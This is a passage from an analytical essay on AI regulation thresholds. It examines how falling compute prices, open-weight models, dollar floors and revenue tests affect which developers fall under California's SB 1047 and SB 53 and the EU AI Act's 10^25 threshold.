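None of these figures applies to a licensing regime, where the main burden is likely to be delay. A company with several products on the market can wait half a year for a permit, but a startup that has raised money for a single large training run may not survive the wait, and it can't be sure of getting the permit at all. The threshold wouldn't protect the startup Chau had in mind, because a startup trying to catch up with OpenAI must eventually cross it. His warning is much stronger against the licensing bills of 2024 than against the executive order.

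SB 1047 fell in between. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Although meant to reassure, this partly supports Chau, because the established companies had those procedures in place and a newcomer would have to build them. The possible penalties were also far larger than the cost of a quarterly report. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, a 10 percent penalty would be $10 million, though only a developer that broke the law would owe it.

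Transformer argued the opposite, that startups would be worse off without a threshold, because regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model and only the largest companies could afford them. This is persuasive against Newsom, who seemed to want regulation based on actual risk regardless of size. But Chau wanted no mandatory tests before release, so he was not proposing to replace the threshold with anything more burdensome.

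### Open-weight models

Open-weight models complicate the question of who gains, because one company bears the legal burden while others benefit from the model. Meta is an incumbent and can afford lawyers, but a law that led it to stop publishing its models would hurt the startups that adapt them, even if the law never applied to those startups.

The executive order posed little threat of this kind, because a developer that publishes its weights can briefly answer a question about how it protects them. SB 1047 posed a greater threat, because the original developer stayed responsible for modified versions unless someone else had spent heavily on the modification. The later text set that amount at $10 million of additional training, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. Almost everyone who adapts an open-weight model spends far less, so the developer would have remained answerable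 for nearly all the versions in circulation. The bill did make one allowance, which was that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was well below 10^26 operations, so the worry was about its successors.

Defenders of thresholds disagree about how to treat open-weight models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that these models may deserve a lower threshold for some duties, since others can train them further and nobody can recall them. Weil and colleagues judged the open models of 2025 clearly beneficial on balance and proposed exempting them, with the option to end the exemption if evidence showed that they materially increased a specific risk. The second approach is closer to Chau's because it requires the government to produce evidence before restricting open models.

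Waiting for proof of harm also carries a risk that grows as open models improve. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the capabilities of leading models will probably reach open models that run on a personal computer in less than a year. A regulator who waited for proof of harm from an open model would act after people had already downloaded it.

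## Whether cheaper computing brings ordinary models under the rules

Chau warned in 2024 that SB 1047's fixed threshold would cover "a wide range of models in roughly four years", partly because compute was getting cheaper. Testing that prediction requires knowing how much a training run of 10^26 operations costs and how fast that cost is falling.

### The price of 10^26 operations

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they run at 40 percent of full speed. Each chip then does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $1.50 to $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $104 million to $139 million.

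Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar estimate in March 2024. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he assumed a price of $2 an hour and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. That gave $69 million, or $104 million after he multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs. On the older A100, which cannot use the 8-bit format, he got $119 million without that allowance. A run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, came to about $10 million.

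The number format matters because the American rules counted operations regardless of their precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do about twice as many operations for the same money, so it moves closer to the threshold without buying a better chip.

### How quickly the price falls

If the price of compute halves every d years, a training run that costs C today will cost C × 2^(−t/d) after t years. Before the current boom, two and a half years was a reasonable estimate of d for graphics processors. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $10 million after about 8 years and $1 million after about 17.

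The price of computing has fallen faster in recent years. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

| Price halves every | Years until a $100 million run costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
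|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 1.7 years | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 2.3 years | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 | 16.6 |

On the central estimate, a training run that cost $100 million in mid-2024 would cost about $20 million in mid-2028, the end of Chau's four-year forecast. Few startups and hardly any university departments could pay that for one model. The price would fall to $10 million around 2030 and $1 million around 2035, so cheaper compute could bring ordinary developers up to the 10^26 threshold, but roughly two to seven years later than Chau's forecast suggests.

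The trend is an average of uneven years. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average pace is similar over a longer period, though. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

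A developer that rents its chips may not see these savings for a while, because rents depend on demand as well as on the quality of the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of actual transactions at $2.74 in mid-October. The 69 million chip-hours would have cost $118 million at $1.70 an hour and $190 million at $2.74. The shortage may already be easing, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November. Still, for more than two years after Chau made his forecast, a small company renting H100s got no closer to the threshold through lower prices.

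### Larger budgets

Models can also cross a fixed threshold because their developers spend more, but those developers are the companies the law was written for. Chau's complaint about ordinary models depends instead on the same training run getting cheaper until someone with a modest budget can afford it.

Higher spending has increased training compute more than cheaper chips have. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better chips account for a factor of 1.49 a year, bigger budgets, longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Measured in doublings, cheaper chips explain roughly a quarter of the growth.

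The models that have crossed the thresholds so far are consistent with this pattern. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu made two each, and Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance and the oil company Saudi Aramco made one each. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26. Grok 4 later became the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

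These counts are minimums, and they are old for such a fast-moving field. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that might exceed 10^25, and it had no figure for some leading systems, such as OpenAI's o3. When it inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests.

Chau also predicted that SB 1047 would probably apply to at least one model released within a year. He was right, since xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. But at the prices used above, Grok-3's training compute would have cost roughly $480 million to $640 million, so xAI was not the kind of startup he was worried about.

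Chau's four-year forecast may prove numerically correct. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection depends much more on investment than on hardware prices, and its middle scenario has the largest training cluster costing $200 billion by 2030. It still partly supports Chau, because in that scenario only about 11 of the models released in 2030 would have at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so most of the 200 would be well behind the leaders. These models would be expensive but no longer at the frontier, and a regulator would have to review them all or raise the threshold.

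### The European threshold

As prices fall, developers reach the European Union's lower threshold, 10^25, five or six years sooner. Clark predicted in 2024 that it would cover far more companies than its drafters expected, because many had already spent $10 million on a training run. He guessed that Mistral's largest model was above the threshold, and Epoch AI later estimated that it was just above. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

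On the central price trend, Clark's $10 million run will cost about $1 million around the end of 2029. If the threshold hasn't moved by then, European law will presume "systemic risk" in models that a small company could pay for with one funding round. Chau's argument about cheap compute is strong here, although he was writing about California.

The AI Act allows the threshold to be updated under Article 51(3) but contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. As of September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the figure in force.

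The blogger Scott Alexander argued against raising the threshold automatically as compute gets cheaper in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, his 2024 defense of SB 1047. If models become dangerous at 10^30 operations, a threshold tied to the price of compute would eventually pass that number and exempt the dangerous models along with the harmless ones. Alexander preferred to keep the threshold fixed until experience showed that models at, say, 10^28 operations were safe. Legislators would then raise it, as they had updated California's original minimum wage of 15 cents an hour.

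Alexander's logic is sound if danger depends on what a model can do and not on how it ranks against others. A model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer because more people can afford one. But he expected the burden on academics and small startups to be thirty years away, and the price trend suggests it is closer to ten. He also relied on a legislature to loosen a safety law promptly, and Chau's view of regulators gave him no reason to expect that.

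### Models that matched 2024 performance

Early drafts of SB 1047 also had a performance clause, which would have covered ordinary models much sooner than the compute threshold. Ball quoted it in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, written the week the bill appeared. The clause covered any model likely to match, on common benchmarks, one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Another paragraph added models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "similar general capability". Ball pointed out that open-source developers specialize in this kind of catching up. New open models were matching GPT-3.5 almost weekly with a small fraction of its parameters.

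Better methods help a developer stay below a plain compute threshold, but under the performance clause they push it over the line, and cheaper chips add to the effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is within the published estimates, and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.49, the cost of matching a 2024 frontier model falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A $100 million model then costs $10 million to match after a year and a half and $1 million after three years. Under a plain compute threshold, the fall to $1 million takes eleven years. Small developers may gain less from new methods, but even if the compute needed only halves each year, the cost of matching the model falls to $1 million in a little over four years.

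The developer of a covered model could avoid some duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption" if the model was no more capable than one already known to lack hazardous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a developer behind the frontier only had to point this out. Chau would answer that the developer had to do so under penalty of perjury. Alexander accepted that the clause was vague about which benchmarks counted, but thought this was unavoidable because any single named benchmark would be too easy to game.

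Chau's forecast of growing coverage was more reasonable for the bill he was reading in early summer than it would have been for a law that only counted operations, because the bill's performance clause would have caused most of the growth. He treated that clause and the fixed compute threshold as separate problems and blamed the threshold for the growth.

### The $100 million floor

In June 2024 legislators removed the performance clause and added the $100 million minimum, measured at average cloud prices, to the 10^26 test. The minimum has no effect while 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. If that cost drops to $50 million, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applies. If the cost starts at Clark's $104 million and follows the 1.7-year trend, the effective threshold would approach 10^27 operations by about 2030.

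Mowshowitz disliked the change because the law would now weaken over time instead of becoming stricter, and he thought the 10^26 test was effectively irrelevant. But he defended the resulting bill against its critics, telling anyone not spending around $100 million on a single model that "this law literally does not apply to you". He expected the change to do little harm to safety, since the largest models would soon use far more compute than $100 million could buy.

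Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that the training-cost floor had "the same fundamental flaws" as the compute threshold. Midha said nobody had defined the cost of training, so it was unclear whether it included researchers' salaries, data, earlier runs, or, when a developer fine-tunes someone else's model, the cost of the original.

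The amendment addressed some of this. It counted only the cost of the computing power used in training, not salaries or data. Under the June text, a developer who fine-tuned a model was responsible for the modified version only if they used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that means $26 million to $35 million of compute at the prices above.

Midha was right that the boundary would be blurry. According to EconoTimes, the median advertised price of an H100 in mid-October 2026 was $3.53 an hour, but customers were paying $2.74. A run of 10^26 operations in Clark's 8-bit format, without his allowance for failures, would have cost $123 million at the advertised price and $95 million at the price customers paid. The bill let developers make a reasonable assessment of the price, so two honest companies could have reached opposite conclusions about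 whether the rules covered such a model. But a company with this problem is spending close to $100 million on compute and can afford the accounting work, so the blurry boundary doesn't support Midha's warning that the definitions would burden academics and small teams.

He also shared Chau's view that the law should target people who misuse models rather than the developers. The dollar floor addresses the objection about cheap compute but cannot address this one.

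### Revenue tests and rules for companies

After the veto, Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which describes the task of regulation as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations" and treats thresholds as a normal tool for this, used in nearly every area of policy. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, attached its duties to a "large developer" instead of a covered model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July 2025 version counted a company as a large developer once it had started training at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, but the bill prescribed no particular safety standard.

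The committee proposed adding a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups. The enacted law raised the figure to $500 million. Companies above that line have the heaviest duties, while smaller developers that pass 10^26 operations have lighter ones, such as publishing a report on a new model. Cheaper compute can still bring a startup under California law, but the startup would have to complete paperwork rather than run a full safety program.

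To keep the definition of a large developer from becoming outdated, the July text would also have let the attorney general update it every year, but not extend it to poorly funded companies or those well behind the frontier. If such companies proved dangerous, the attorney general would have had to go back to the legislature. Under the final law, only legislators can change the definition.

Other proposals would regulate companies according to their revenue or their spending on AI research, rather than the models they train. The price of compute would then have no direct effect on which companies the rules cover, and a company would know its status before planning a training run. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it sells anything, so a revenue test would miss it. Research spending would be a better measure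 for such a company.

Combining a revenue test with a fixed compute threshold can also bring ordinary models under the rules when large companies train them. Saudi Aramco already has a model trained with just over 10^25 operations, and its revenue is far above any limit a legislature would choose. As computing prices fall, more oil companies, banks and retailers will be able to train models with 10^26 operations for their own use. The rules would apply to them even though their models would be years behind the frontier.
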